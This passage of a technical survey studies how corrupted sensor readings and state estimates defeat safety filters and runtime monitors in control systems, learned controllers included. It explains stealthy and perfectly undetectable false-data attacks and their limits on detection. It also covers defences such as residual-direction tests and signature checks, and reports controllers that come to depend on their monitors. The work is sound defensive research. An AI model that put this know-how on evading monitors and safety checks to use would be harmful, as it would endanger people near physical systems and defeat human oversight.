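Suppose the vehicle is really at x₁ = −0.5, moving at 0.9 m/s. Then h = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and the cap is 0.19/0.9 − 1, or −0.79, so the filter has to brake at nearly four fifths of full force. If the estimate has the right speed but puts the vehicle at −0.7, h is 0.59 and the cap is −0.34. Braking that gently at the true state makes the margin fall at 1.18 per second, but the inequality allows only 0.38.

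The table shows the same calculation for other errors, assuming that each error stays constant and that the controller keeps proposing more acceleration than the filter allows. The last column is the time until full braking could no longer prevent a collision.

| Estimate too far back by | Highest acceleration accepted | Time until a collision is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.79 | never |
| 0.05 m | −0.68 | 0.53 s |
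| 0.1 m | −0.57 | 0.33 s |
| 0.2 m | −0.34 | 0.19 s |
| 0.5 m | +0.32 | 0.09 s |

With the error of 0.2 m, the vehicle hits the barrier after about 0.7 seconds, at roughly 0.5 m/s. The filter is braking the whole time. It keeps h(x̂) positive, exactly as designed, but h(x̂) is the true margin plus 0.4, so what it enforces is

x₁ ≤ 0.2 − x₂²/2.

The filter applies a rule that would be correct if the barrier were 0.2 m further on. A better barrier function would not help, because any rule that depends on position shifts with the estimate.

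The residual does not reveal the error. Readings that are all 0.2 m too far back are the same readings that a vehicle 0.2 m further back would produce if it made the same movements. Neither of the model's two equations has position on its right-hand side, so they describe this imaginary vehicle as well as the real one, and the observer tracks it just as closely. The residual can respond only while the offset is growing, which takes twenty seconds with the slipping sensor from the earlier example. After that, the residual returns to zero apart from noise, but the offset remains.

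This depends on the dynamics being the same at every position. If the track got steeper towards the barrier, a false position would make the observer predict the wrong acceleration, leaving a lasting residual. A spring between the vehicle and the barrier would have the same effect. But vehicles often operate on surfaces where the dynamics are similar everywhere.

The direction of the error matters as much as its size. If the estimate puts the vehicle at −0.3 instead of −0.5, the cap is −1.23, which is more braking than the vehicle can deliver. The filter then brakes fully, and the vehicle stops early but safely. So with a single barrier, an error towards the barrier reduces performance but not safety. A pendulum that must not tip too far either way has no harmless direction of error, because an error away from one limit is an error towards the other.

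### What counts as deactivation?

The estimate in the example deactivates the filter by Arnström and Teixeira's definition, because every acceleration above −0.79 and up to −0.34 satisfies the inequality at the estimated state but violates it at the true one. The filter is still braking at a third of full force, so "deactivates" here does not mean that it is switched off.

The definition also includes harmless errors. An error of one centimetre raises the cap from −0.79 to −0.77, so near the barrier ordinary measurement noise deactivates the filter about half the time. This is harmless because the vehicle can violate the inequality without crashing. At a margin of 0.19 it can still stop, and if the estimate recovers within the times in the table, the filter brakes harder and prevents the collision. Far from the barrier, even a large error may not deactivate the filter. At x₁ = −3 and half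 a metre per second, for example, the cap is far above full throttle with or without the 0.2 m error. An error is dangerous when it is large compared with the remaining margin and persists.

To compensate for estimation error, some filters subtract an allowance from h before checking the inequality. Stafström and colleagues tested one on their stable two-variable system, whose estimation error stays below 1.22 in normal operation but can reach 19.37 under attack. They set the proposed action so that, without a filter, the system would settle well outside the safe set. With an allowance based on 1.22, the filter kept the system safe against ordinary disturbances, but under false measurements the system ended up where it would have gone with no filter. The disturbances in this simulation were random, so the failure did not require the unfavourable disturbances that the worst-case bound assumes.

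With an allowance based on 19.37, the system stayed safe in both cases. But it had started only two units from the edge of the safe set, so an allowance that large keeps it far from the edge even when there is no attack. Stafström and colleagues warn that such a margin may degrade control performance. In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) instead enforced the inequality on a drone at every state consistent with the measurements.

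### How small residuals inflate the margin

The offset in the vehicle example could come from a slipping sensor, which has no connection to the safe set. Arnström and Teixeira asked how much faster the filter fails if someone chooses the false measurements with the safe set in mind. A residual that stays within the detector's threshold d can raise the margin at the estimate at a rate of up to

d ‖Lᵀ∇h(x̂)‖.

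An attacker can provably reach this rate at every moment without triggering the detector. The term is never negative, so it never reverses the corruption's accumulated effect. It is also proportional to the observer's gain, so even a very small threshold can allow a large effect.

The simulation uses the vehicle and the inequality above. The vehicle starts at rest at x₁ = −1.75, and the controller proposes full throttle for all three seconds. The detector's threshold is 0.001, but the noise settings give a Kalman gain of about 32, so a residual of 0.001 can still shift the estimate by about 0.03 every second. By the end of the run, the position error is on the order of 0.1 metres, about a hundred times the threshold.

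The estimated trajectory stayed inside the safe set throughout, while the true one left it and crossed the barrier. The perceived margin stops growing because the filter treats each increase as real and lets the vehicle move closer to the barrier. In this set-up the margin levels off near 0.03, so a display of it would show nothing unusual, only a vehicle standing close to the barrier.

For comparison, Arnström and Teixeira ran the simulation with false residuals of the same size but in random directions, and the filter kept working. Random errors push the estimate towards the barrier as often as away from it, so most of their effect cancels out. The directed errors drove the vehicle out of the safe set sooner when the sensors measured both position and speed than when they measured only position. The attacker also controlled the extra sensor, so although an extra sensor usually helps, this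 one gave them another way to move the estimate.

Arnström and Teixeira (2025) simulated an inverted pendulum with its angle limited to 0.25 radians. Although the attacker started without knowing the design, the pendulum still left its safe set while the estimate stayed inside. The residuals were no larger than the measurement noise, but under attack they were clearly biased in one direction.

### Testing which way the residuals point

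Arnström and Teixeira built a countermeasure on that bias. An ordinary detector looks at the size of the residual and ignores its direction. But when false measurements inflate the margin, the corrections they cause keep pointing towards the inside of the safe set, and genuine noise has no reason to do that. In every cycle the test computes a score

ρ = ∇h(x̂)ᵀ L r / ( d ‖Lᵀ∇h(x̂)‖ ).

The numerator is the rate at which the current residual raises the margin. The denominator is the highest rate that any residual within the detector's threshold could achieve. A score of 1 means the residual is raising the margin as fast as it can without triggering the detector, and a score of −1 means it is lowering the margin equally fast. The test averages the score over the last T seconds and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a level ν.

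For the vehicle with only a position sensor, the score is the residual divided by the threshold. It is positive when the measured position is further from the barrier than the observer predicted.

In the simulation, T was 0.25 seconds and ν was 0.9. The directed errors gave a score of exactly 1 throughout, and the test detected them after about 0.2 seconds, roughly the time a constant score of 1 takes to raise the average from zero to 0.9. Random errors of the same size averaged out and correctly raised no alarm, since they did no harm. The test needs no new sensor and very little computation, because the filter already has h and its gradient, and the observer already has L and r.

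The test would miss an attack that keeps the score below ν. The score is a fraction of the detector's threshold, so a residual that points inwards at 85% of the threshold scores 0.85, passes both tests, and inflates the margin at 85% of the full rate. With ν = 0.9, the test slows an attacker who knows about it by only a tenth.

Engineers could lower ν, but they would have to average over a longer period to keep noise from triggering false alarms. Suppose the threshold is three standard deviations of the noise, and the residuals are independent from one cycle to the next, as they are for a Kalman filter with a correct model. The average of 100 scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so ν = 0.15 would rarely cause a false alarm. It would also limit a lasting inward push to about a sixth of what ν = 0.9 allows. But at ten cycles a second, the window is ten seconds long, and a vehicle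 close to a barrier may reach it sooner than that. A slightly wrong model can also cause false alarms. If the brakes are stronger than the model assumes, the vehicle keeps stopping shorter than predicted, and the residuals point inwards even when nobody is interfering.

Slow corruption is even harder to detect. When the sensor slips by a millimetre per cycle, the residual shifts by at most about 2 mm, which gives a score of 0.04 against the vehicle detector's threshold of about 5 cm at its 1% setting. The score then drops back to zero because the observer's speed estimate falls slightly to account for the steady slip. Once an offset stops growing, it no longer affects the score, so the test can catch an error only as it develops.

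The score also depends on the gradient of h at the current estimate. When a vehicle is standing still, a small change in its estimated speed has almost no effect on h, so false corrections to the speed barely change the score. But a few seconds later, the wrong speed produces a wrong position, which does affect h. The test is therefore best used alongside the size-based detector, where it makes the fastest way of deactivating the filter easy to detect.

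### When would a learned controller propose an unsafe action?

Deactivating the safety filter only permits an unsafe action. Arnström and Teixeira call it a necessary first step, after which an attacker would still have to change the proposed action. Their vehicle simulation omits this second step because its controller proposes full throttle throughout.

In practice the second step may not be necessary. In the pendulum study, an ordinary feedback law was meant to hold the pendulum upright, and the pendulum left its safe set even though nobody altered the controller's commands. A controller that acts on the same false estimate as the filter corrects for the wrong angle, and gravity then pulls the pendulum out of the safe set. Likewise, if the estimate for the vehicle is −0.7, a careful controller might reasonably propose an acceleration of −0.34.

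Another reason comes from how engineers train learned controllers. Reinforcement learning adjusts a controller by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. When a filter is active during training, the reward depends on the action after correction. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines the training problem this way, treating the filter as part of the learner's surroundings. At the true state (−0.5, 0.9), every proposal from −0.79 up to full throttle then leads to the same acceleration, motion and reward. Training therefore doesn't favour −0.79 over full throttle, and the controller may end up proposing either.

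Oh and colleagues prove that if a filter blocks every unsafe action and no safe one, training with it is safe, and the controller performs as well in the long run as the best controller that never breaks the rules, as long as the same filter stays in place. This is a good argument for training with a filter. But the theorem defines the filter as a function of the true state, and the controller may rely on that filter completely.

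Experiments show that some controllers come to rely on a safety monitor, though not all do. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers with several kinds of safety monitor and tested them with the monitor on and off. In a two-dimensional spacecraft docking task, one group docked in 92% of attempts with the monitor and 34% without it. On a pendulum task, the corresponding group did equally well with the monitor on or off. Whether a controller became dependent varied even between training runs that differed only in their random seed. Penalising the controller whenever the monitor intervened made dependence less likely, but in the two-dimensional docking task success still fell from 73% to 46% when the monitor was off.

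Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) reported a starker case in *Safety Filtering While Training*. Their controllers flew a simulated quadrotor along a figure of eight that reached slightly beyond the permitted area, so following the path closely meant pushing against the limits. Controllers trained behind the filter with only a small penalty for corrections scored 212.6 out of a possible 250 with the filter and 11.2 without it. With a penalty a hundred times larger, they scored 210.7 in both conditions. Without the filter, however, every group in the comparison violated the constraints, including those whose training had penalised violations or corrections.

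Training without a filter and adding one afterwards doesn't avoid the problem either. Wu, Yang and colleagues did this in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) with four-legged robots that play a touchdown game against each other. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In some states the robots kept proposing unsafe actions, and the filter had to step in often. For one training method, adding the filter raised the share of simulated games without a safety violation from 69.1% to 91.5%.

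None of these experiments used a false state estimate, and switching a filter off is a more severe change than moving its boundary by 0.2 m, so the results cannot be used to predict how often a deactivated filter would lead to an accident. They do show that unsafe proposals are common enough that an attacker may not need to supply them. Designers should therefore record how often the filter intervenes. A controller that the filter corrects in every other cycle near the boundary relies on the state estimate for its safety far more than one that the filter rarely corrects, even if both have perfect safety records.

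### Other checks that start from the same estimate

Control barrier functions are only one way to build a safety filter. Arnström and Teixeira's 2025 definition of deactivation covers any filter that computes a set of safe actions from the state estimate and replaces the proposed action with the nearest one in that set. They name predictive and reachability-based filters as examples.

A *predictive safety filter* simulates possible sequences of actions to find one that starts close to the proposed action, respects all constraints over a limited horizon, and ends in a region where a known controller can keep the system safe from then on. In the version Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe, the filter also predicts a band of possible states around the path to allow for errors in the model. But both the path and the band start from the current state, which the filter treats as known. In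 their flights with a real quadrotor, an external motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, which few drones have outside a laboratory.

Suppose the vehicle's controller proposes to coast for 0.3 seconds and then brake. From the estimated position of −0.7 m, the filter predicts that the vehicle will coast to −0.43 m and stop at about −0.03 m, just short of the barrier, so it approves the action. The real vehicle coasts from −0.5 m to −0.23 m, needs 0.4 m to stop, and hits the barrier at about 0.6 m/s. A longer forecast would not change the decision, because the forecast already runs until the vehicle stops. A band for model error would help only if it happened to be wide enough to cover the error in the starting position as well.

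*Reachability analysis* calculates in advance the states from which a system can still avoid failure, despite any disturbance within assumed limits. Oh and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate this calculation and built two safety filters from them. The first looks up a learned safety value and overrides the controller when the value is too low. The second simulates the proposed action followed by a learned fallback manoeuvre, and checks that the simulated robot reaches a state known to be safe, such as standing still. In their tests, the second filter allowed no violations during training, while the first allowed some because of errors in the network. These results show how well each filter works when the state estimate is correct. When the estimate is wrong, the first filter looks up the value of a state the robot is not in, and the second starts its simulation from that state.

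Wu and colleagues go further and train their filter against an opponent that tries to make the robot fail. This protects against the worst moves an opponent could make, but the filter still needs both players' positions. In the hardware tests, those came from trackers on the robot and on its human opponent.

The crude one-cycle filter that braked too late in the first vehicle example is a *simplex* monitor, a design that switches to a simpler backup controller. Hamilton and colleagues include this design in their comparison. A wrong estimate can delay the switch and can also make the backup act in the wrong direction. In their pendulum task, the backup applies a torque proportional to the measured angle and in the opposite direction. If the pendulum leans 0.05 radians to the right but is estimated to lean 0.05 to the left, the backup pushes it to the right, in the same direction as gravity,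 and it falls faster than it would with no torque. The vehicle avoids this problem because its backup is full braking, which works the same at every position.

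## Can a better detector always find the corruption?

A better detector can sometimes find the corruption much sooner. In the earlier example, false measurements shifted every residual by a tenth of its standard deviation, and an operator who counted alarms needed about eight hours to notice. With the same data, an operator who averages the residuals needs about forty seconds. The average of 400 residuals has a standard deviation only a twentieth of a single residual's, so the shift is twice the standard deviation of the average.

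Proving that corruption evades one detector does not show that it evades others. To find out whether it can evade every possible detector, we have to compare the data with and without corruption.

### Detection as a choice between two distributions

The record of all readings that the control computer has received up to some moment is random because of noise. In normal operation it follows some probability distribution P, and under a given kind of corruption it follows another distribution, Q. A detector is any rule that takes a record and either raises an alarm or doesn't. Its false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm under P, and its true-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm under Q. A detector that ignores the record and raises an alarm at random 5% of the time has a rate of 5% in both cases, so a detector's usefulness depends on how far its true-alarm rate exceeds its false-alarm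 rate.

Khazraei and Pajic (2022), in *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, also let the detector read the controller's internal state. This gives the detector no new information if it already has the full record of readings, because the controller computes its internal state from them.

The *Neyman-Pearson lemma*, a basic result in statistics, identifies the best rule: raise an alarm when the record is sufficiently more probable under Q than under P. No other rule with the same false-alarm rate has a higher true-alarm rate. It follows that the largest possible gap between the two rates is the *total variation distance*

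TV(P, Q) = ½ ∫ |p(y) − q(y)| dy

where p and q are the probability densities. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For a single Gaussian residual, a shift of three standard deviations gives a distance of 0.87, and a shift of a tenth gives 0.04. To reach this limit, a designer would have to know both distributions exactly, including what the attacker is doing. Real detectors do worse.

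Total variation is hard to compute for long records because it does not add up from one cycle to the next. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* does:

KL(Q‖P) = ∫ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) ) dy.

This is the average evidence of corruption in a record, measured as the logarithm of how much more probable the record is under Q. Each cycle adds to the total. With Gaussian noise, a shift of δ standard deviations adds δ²/2 per cycle.

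Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, use the known inequality TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)) to turn the divergence into a limit on every detector. If

KL(Q‖P) ≤ log( 1 / (1 − ε²) )

then no detector's true-alarm rate exceeds its false-alarm rate by more than ε. For ε = 0.1 the right-hand side is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% would then have at most an 11% chance of raising an alarm under attack. The bound is cautious. A single shift of 0.14 standard deviations produces this much divergence, and the best possible detector would gain less than 0.06 from it. Nor does the bound work in reverse, since a larger divergence does not guarantee detection.

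They call an attack *ε-stealthy* if the limit holds at every moment after the attack begins. For an attack to stay hidden indefinitely, the divergence it adds per cycle must therefore shrink toward zero. Earlier definitions limited only the average divergence per cycle, which lets evidence accumulate. The steady shift of a tenth of a standard deviation adds 0.005 per cycle, but at ten cycles a second the total reaches 5 after 100 seconds, and the best detector's advantage is then 0.89.

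### The fake state

Traces can fade while the damage grows. Consider again a system with one state variable that multiplies itself by 1.2 every cycle, now with a random push w in each cycle:

x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k) + w(k).

The pushes have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the sensor is accurate enough to ignore its noise. The controller halves the measured deviation from the target every cycle. Now let someone subtract an amount s from each reading, starting at 0.01 and growing by the system's own factor of 1.2. The readings then describe a *fake state*, x − s, which follows

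x(k+1) − s(k+1) = 1.2 [x(k) − s(k)] + u(k) + w(k).

The real state follows the same rule. The controller acts on the false readings, so it keeps the fake state near the target, with the same small random movements as in a healthy system. The real state is the fake state plus s, and s passes 10 after 38 cycles.

A detector could notice only the start of the corruption, when the readings jump by 0.01. That jump is a tenth of a standard deviation of the random push, so a slightly different push in the previous cycle would have put a healthy system in the same place. The total divergence between corrupted and healthy readings is therefore 0.005, and no detector's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than 0.04, no matter how long it watches. A starting jump one-tenth as large lowers that limit to 0.004 and delays the damage by only 13 cycles.

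Khazraei and colleagues extend this idea to nonlinear plants whose controller may be a neural network that maps camera images and other readings directly to actions. The false images must show what the camera would record if the system were in the fake state. They prove that, under conditions on how strongly nonlinear the plant and controller are, an attacker can push the system a chosen distance from its operating point while the attack stays ε-stealthy for some ε. The guarantee holds with the probability that a healthy system would have stayed near its operating point for as long as the attack takes. The attack takes less time when the plant is more unstable.

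*Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2023) gives a more general version with two main conditions. First, two copies of the controlled system with different starting states but the same disturbances must approach each other exponentially fast. Second, two copies of the plant by itself, with almost the same starting state and the same inputs, must be able to end up arbitrarily far apart. If both conditions hold, an attacker with full knowledge and control of all sensors can make the deviation as large and ε as small as desired. The first condition is close to what control engineers try to achieve, and the second describes many systems that need a controller.

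They also prove that the observer's state estimate converges to the one it would have produced without an attack. A safety filter that uses this estimate would therefore compute a normal safety margin throughout.

### Why good control can make hiding easier

In Khazraei and colleagues' theorem, the conditions for a hidden attack become easier to meet as the controlled system converges faster. This is a concern because fast convergence is usually a sign of a good controller.

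A real attacker makes mistakes. If they misjudge the true state of a nonlinear plant, the fake state gets a small extra push in every cycle that a healthy system would not get. The controller corrects this push like any other disturbance, so a loop that corrects faster leaves less trace of the attacker's mistake. The accumulated effect is at most twice the push if the loop halves deviations every cycle, but it can reach ten times the push if the loop removes only a tenth per cycle.

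Good perception has a similar effect. For a linear plant with a linear controller, the proven limit on detection protects the attacker less as the image-processing network's error grows. Khazraei and colleagues note that large errors would make the system more resilient but also degrade control when nobody is attacking.

Both results concern what the proofs can guarantee, and the simulations did not compare fast loops with slow ones, so I would not read either result as advice to build worse controllers. In the one-variable example, where the attacker makes no mistakes, the loop's speed makes no difference because the fake state follows the healthy system's rule at any speed.

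### A pendulum and a lane-keeping car

Khazraei and colleagues simulated two systems, each with a controller that deep reinforcement learning had trained to act directly on images.

The first system was an inverted pendulum on a fixed base. The controller received camera images and a noisy measurement of the rod's angular velocity, and chose the torque. A second network, trained on 500 pictures, estimated the angle from the images for a chi-squared detector. The attack drove the rod out of its safe region by replacing each image with one that showed the rod at a slightly different angle and altering the velocity reading to match. The detector's residuals stayed at their normal level when the attacker knew the true state to within 0.05, but rose when the attacker's error was larger. They also stayed normal under a variant of the attack that used only the plant's equations, with no estimate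 of the current state.

The second was a car travelling at 25 m/s. Its controller steered using images of the lane lines and a noisy heading measurement, while two detectors, a chi-squared test and a CUSUM test, monitored the residuals. The false images shifted the lane lines sideways, and the car drifted left or right depending on the sign of a tiny initial offset. Over 1,000 runs, both detectors raised alarms as often after the attack began as before it. Their false-alarm rate was 5%, or five false alarms a second at 100 cycles a second. No practical detector could be that sensitive, so the result does not depend on a lax threshold.

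The car also shows that a small error can become large even when the plant is not violently unstable. A sideways offset does not grow on its own, but a heading error keeps adding to it. At 25 m/s, the initial heading offset of 0.001 radians moves the car sideways by 2.5 cm every second, or 75 cm in 30 seconds.

These runs support the theory less directly than the paper suggests. For the pendulum, one condition of the theorem requires a measure of nonlinearity to stay below 0.057, but the constants printed in the paper put it above 0.08. For the car, the printed constants give about 0.032, not the 0.0106 the paper reports, and the limit is 0.032. The attacks still worked, which is possible because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that fails them is not necessarily safe, as Khazraei and colleagues say.

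### What the attacker has to know and control

The theorems assume an attacker who knows the plant's dynamics exactly. Khazraei and Pajic tested attackers who knew less, using a simulated cart that balances a pole. An attacker who used a linear approximation of the dynamics did well while the pole was nearly upright, but by the time it leaned 23 degrees, the CUSUM detector's alarm rate was almost ten times its normal value. An attacker who had the correct nonlinear equations but a poor estimate of the current state could also trigger the detectors.

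To attack a linear plant, the attacker needs to know only how the state evolves by itself and what the sensors measure, not the controller, the observer's gain or the current action. The action cancels out of the gap between the real and fake states, as it did out of the estimation error, so keeping it secret or adding an unknown input to it does not by itself stop the attack. These measures help when an action's effect depends on the state, because the attacker then has to know or estimate the action to compute the gap. For example, a drone's thrust pushes in a different direction when the drone tilts.

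The requirement to control the sensors is harder to meet, because the attacker must again alter every sensor that responds to the growing deviation. In the example, if the attacker cannot alter a second sensor with a standard deviation of 0.1, its reading differs from the false one by more than five standard deviations after 22 cycles. Even a crude comparison then reveals the corruption at a deviation of about 0.55 instead of 10. The evidence now grows with the square of the deviation, so the proof no longer applies.

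For a camera, controlling the sensor means controlling the whole image. Khazraei and colleagues allow changes of any size, whereas most research on fooling neural networks adds small disturbances to a picture. They acknowledge that physical tricks in front of the sensor may not give an attacker this much control, so the attacker would have to get into the camera's software or its connection to the controller. Their theorem shows only that suitable images exist. Producing them on a real road, with other traffic and moving shadows in every frame, is much harder than shifting lane lines in a simulation.

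The attacker also needs noise to hide the attack, and in Khazraei and Pajic's cart simulations, more noise made the attack harder to detect.

### Stable plants give the detector a chance

If the state in the example were multiplied by 0.8 each cycle instead of 1.2, the gap between the real and fake states would shrink by a fifth every cycle. To hold the gap at 1, the attacker would have to add 0.2 every cycle, which is two standard deviations of the random push and easy to detect. Holding it at 0.05 would take only a tenth of a standard deviation per cycle, but averaging reveals that steady shift, the same one described at the start of this section, in under a minute. A better detector therefore helps with stable plants. How much it helps depends on how well engineers know the normal distribution P, because a slightly wrong model also produces a small steady shift.

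Even without detection, a stable plant can limit the damage. *Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khazraei, 2023) considers a controller that discards any reading further than a threshold η from its nominal value. It proves that if the plant and the controller's internal dynamics are both stable, no sensor attack, stealthy or not, can push the state beyond a fixed distance, which grows with η. The proof assumes that the attack does not change the nominal values. That suits a known operating range, but it does not directly cover an observer that predicts the nominal values from readings the attacker has already altered. For an unstable plant, discarding outliers does not help against a fake state, because the fake readings stay close to normal.

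### Perfect invisibility from symmetry

An attacker who can alter the commands as well as the measurements may not need an unstable plant, or noise to hide in. Ueda and Kwon (2024), in *Perfectly Undetectable Reflection and Scaling False Data Injection Attacks via Affine Transformation*, demonstrated this on a Turtlebot 3, a small two-wheeled robot that a separate computer steered over a network. The computer sends a forward speed v and a turning rate ω, and the robot's position (x, y) and heading θ change at the rates

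ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ, θ̇ = ω.

Nothing in these equations distinguishes left from right, so if someone reverses every turn command, the robot drives the mirror image of the intended path. If they also mirror the position and heading that the robot reports, the computer receives exactly the data that a correctly driving robot would have sent. The equations also hold for a path of any size, so halving the speed commands and doubling the reported displacement also produces the expected data. The constant position offset that defeated the vehicle's safety filter near the barrier relied on the same kind of symmetry.

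The distributions P and Q are now identical, so the divergence between them is zero and no detector can do better than random guessing. Ueda and Kwon note that *watermarking*, in which the controller adds known random signals to its commands, also fails because the reported motion responds to those signals exactly as it should.

In the experiment, the robot was supposed to follow a wavy path. The data its computer received showed it doing so, and the tracking errors looked the same with and without the attack. Overhead video showed that the robot had driven a mirror image of the path in one case and a half-size version in the other. The attacker needed to know the robot's starting pose and the form of its equations, but not its dimensions, control law or gains. Ueda and Kwon compared tracking errors and did not run a residual detector, but such a detector could not detect an attack that left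 the data identical.

The equations of motion have this symmetry, but the robot's surroundings seldom do. The computer in this experiment received only the estimated position and heading. If it had also received the robot's laser scans, it could have compared them with a map. In an ordinary room, the scans would not have matched the map at the mirrored pose.

Ueda and Kwon propose a different check, which they call a *state monitoring signature function*. The robot computes a number Φ from its true position and sends it with its other data. The computer calculates Φ from the reported position and compares the two. The choice of function matters because an attacker may alter the signature as well. The sum x² + y² would not work. Doubling the reported distances always multiplies it by four, so the attacker can multiply the signature by four to match, and mirroring the path about an axis does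 not change it. Mixing powers prevents the attacker from using a single factor. For x² + x⁴, doubling x from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the result by 6.4, but doubling it from 1 to 2 multiplies it by 10. Their example is a fourth-degree polynomial in x and y with mixed terms that also break the mirror symmetry. Along the paths from the experiment, the two values of Φ clearly disagreed under both attacks.

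The protection lasts only as long as the function stays secret. An attacker who can read both the positions and the signatures can try to reconstruct the function from them. Two standard regression methods failed to do this with three seconds of data from the wavy path (150 samples), because the samples covered too little of the area. With 1,000 samples from a simulated spiral across the whole workspace, the reconstruction had a normalised error of only 0.059. Ueda and Kwon therefore recommend changing the coefficients before each run. The check also relies on the robot's own positioning system being correct. If an attacker makes that system report a false position, the robot and the computer calculate Φ from the same false position, so the two values agree and the check passes.

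## What changes when the controller is learned?

The failures described so far mostly don't require a learned controller. The control action cancels out of the estimation error, so the error grows in the same way whether a neural network or a textbook formula chose the action. Khazraei, Hallyburton and colleagues studied conventional designs for a pendulum, a car and a drone in *Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022). Each design had a feedback controller, an extended Kalman filter (the version for nonlinear systems) and a residual test. In simulation, false measurements caused large estimation errors but rarely triggered alarms.

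Learning changes how much engineers can inspect beforehand and how well they can predict what the controller will do with a false reading. It doesn't change the vulnerability of the state estimate itself. Replacing a neural network with a classical controller does not protect the estimate if the sensors and observer stay the same.

### No state estimate to inspect

In a *modular* design, the observer, controller and detector are separate programs that pass the state estimate between them as numbers with a known meaning. An engineer can log the estimated position and check it with a tape measure. An *end-to-end* controller is a single neural network that turns sensor readings directly into actions. Large networks of this kind, called *vision-language-action models*, are now used in robotics. They take camera images, a written instruction and often the robot's joint readings, and output movements.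 Such a network must encode something about where the arm and the cup are, but none of its internal numbers is labelled as a position or comes with a predicted reading from which to compute a residual.

Engineers can add a separate estimator alongside a learned controller, as in the image-based pendulum simulation, where a second network estimated the angle for the chi-squared test. The test then checks the second network's estimate, which may be right when the controller's internal representation of the state is wrong, or vice versa.

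Another option is a learned *world model*, a network that predicts the coming observations. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes a robot that raises an alarm when the average prediction error, a learned version of the observer's residual, passes a threshold. The method assumes that the controller is unreliable wherever the world model predicts badly, because both learned from the same data. However, a small prediction error does not mean that the controller is reliable, because false observations can also behave like those in training and so be predicted well.

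Wang, Xu and Li (2026) recover part of the missing estimate in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*. They use the joint readings, the arm's geometry and the camera's calibration to compute where the arm should appear in the image. They then find the image regions whose features inside the model look most like a robot, and measure how far those regions are from the expected ones.

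They tested this mainly against *adversarial patches*, which are patterns placed in the camera's view to disrupt the model, but also against images with a phantom second arm. Their measure of detection, which several studies below also use, is the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On two models, the method averaged at least 0.95 against every attack. The phantom arm looks natural, and five detectors that used only the image scored between 0.48 and 0.78 on it.

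When a real robot arm was told to put a toy duck in a bowl, the model succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and 5 of 20 with one. With the defence, which also masks the suspicious part of the image, it succeeded in 16 of 20. Wang and colleagues then designed patches to evade the check as well as disrupt the model, but those that evaded it did little more harm than random noise.

That is encouraging as a defense against patches, but an attacker who controls the camera's software can change the whole image. The check would also miss an attack that changed how the model perceived the duck without changing the arm's appearance. It assumes the joint readings are genuine, so it would miss false readings paired with a matching false image.

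### What training on honest observations leaves out

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a controller for acting on observations that are noisy but not corrupted. If a reading of 0.7 m always meant about 0.7 m during training, a controller that allowed for corrupted readings would have received less reward. Classical controllers make no such allowance either, but their designers specify how strongly each sensor affects the action. In a learned controller, training determines this weighting, and it differs a great deal from model to model.

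Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, tested nine vision-language-action models on a simulated arm with faults in its hardware and set-up. For the eight models that ran every group of tasks, moderate noise in the reported hand position made almost no difference, lowering average success from 0.932 to 0.931. This average slightly overstates the models' tolerance to noise, because two of the eight do not take the reported position as an input. But OpenVLA-OFT, which does, kept its normal success rate on one group of tasks even when the reported position was completely corrupted, apparently because it locates the arm by camera. X-VLA's success rate fell from 0.976 to 0.777 at the highest noise level.

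In the much smaller model of *PredVLA* (2026), joint readings mattered more than images. Mixing in half of the image data from an unrelated episode changed the success rate by less than five percentage points. Mixing in a quarter of the joint data lowered it by about five points on two groups of tasks and almost fifty on a third. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) cites a warning that joint readings can dominate the camera so strongly that a robot continues the motions of a task even when it is visibly failing. The list of inputs does not show which ones matter, so an evaluator has to corrupt each input in turn and measure the effect.

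Even a model that ignores the reported position can depend on a state estimate in the controller beneath it. OpenVLA-OFT outputs desired movements, and a conventional arm controller carries them out using its own estimate of where the arm is. When Cui and colleagues put the noise into that lower estimate, success fell from 0.960 to 0.470 at a noise level of 2 cm. The arm no longer moved as commanded, although the neural network was as robust as before.

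### Small perturbations and false histories

Much research on attacking learned controllers grew out of image classification, where researchers look for tiny changes to a picture that make a classifier mislabel it. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* counts perturbed observations among the most studied attacks on such controllers. Researchers typically set a fixed limit, called a *budget*, on how much each observation may change.

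A budget that limits the error in each reading does not require successive readings to be consistent with each other. The vehicle approaching the barrier at 1 m/s covers 10 cm per cycle. If one position reading is 5 cm too far forward and the next is 5 cm too far back, the vehicle seems to have stopped, and a residual test can detect the inconsistency. A researcher with a 5 cm budget would test this corruption, but never the constant 20 cm offset that deactivated the safety filter.

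Khazraei, Hallyburton and colleagues make the general point that in a system with memory, hidden false measurements can grow past any fixed limit if the controlled system is unstable. Studying a bounded change at one instant makes sense for an image classifier, because its output depends only on the current picture.

The usual defences are designed for small perturbations. *Randomised smoothing* adds random noise to the controller's observations so that a small deliberate change makes little difference amid the noise. *Adversarial training* trains the controller against an opponent that perturbs its observations. Neither removes a consistent offset. For example, if a position estimate is 20 cm off, adding noise leaves it 20 cm off on average.

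### Illusory attacks

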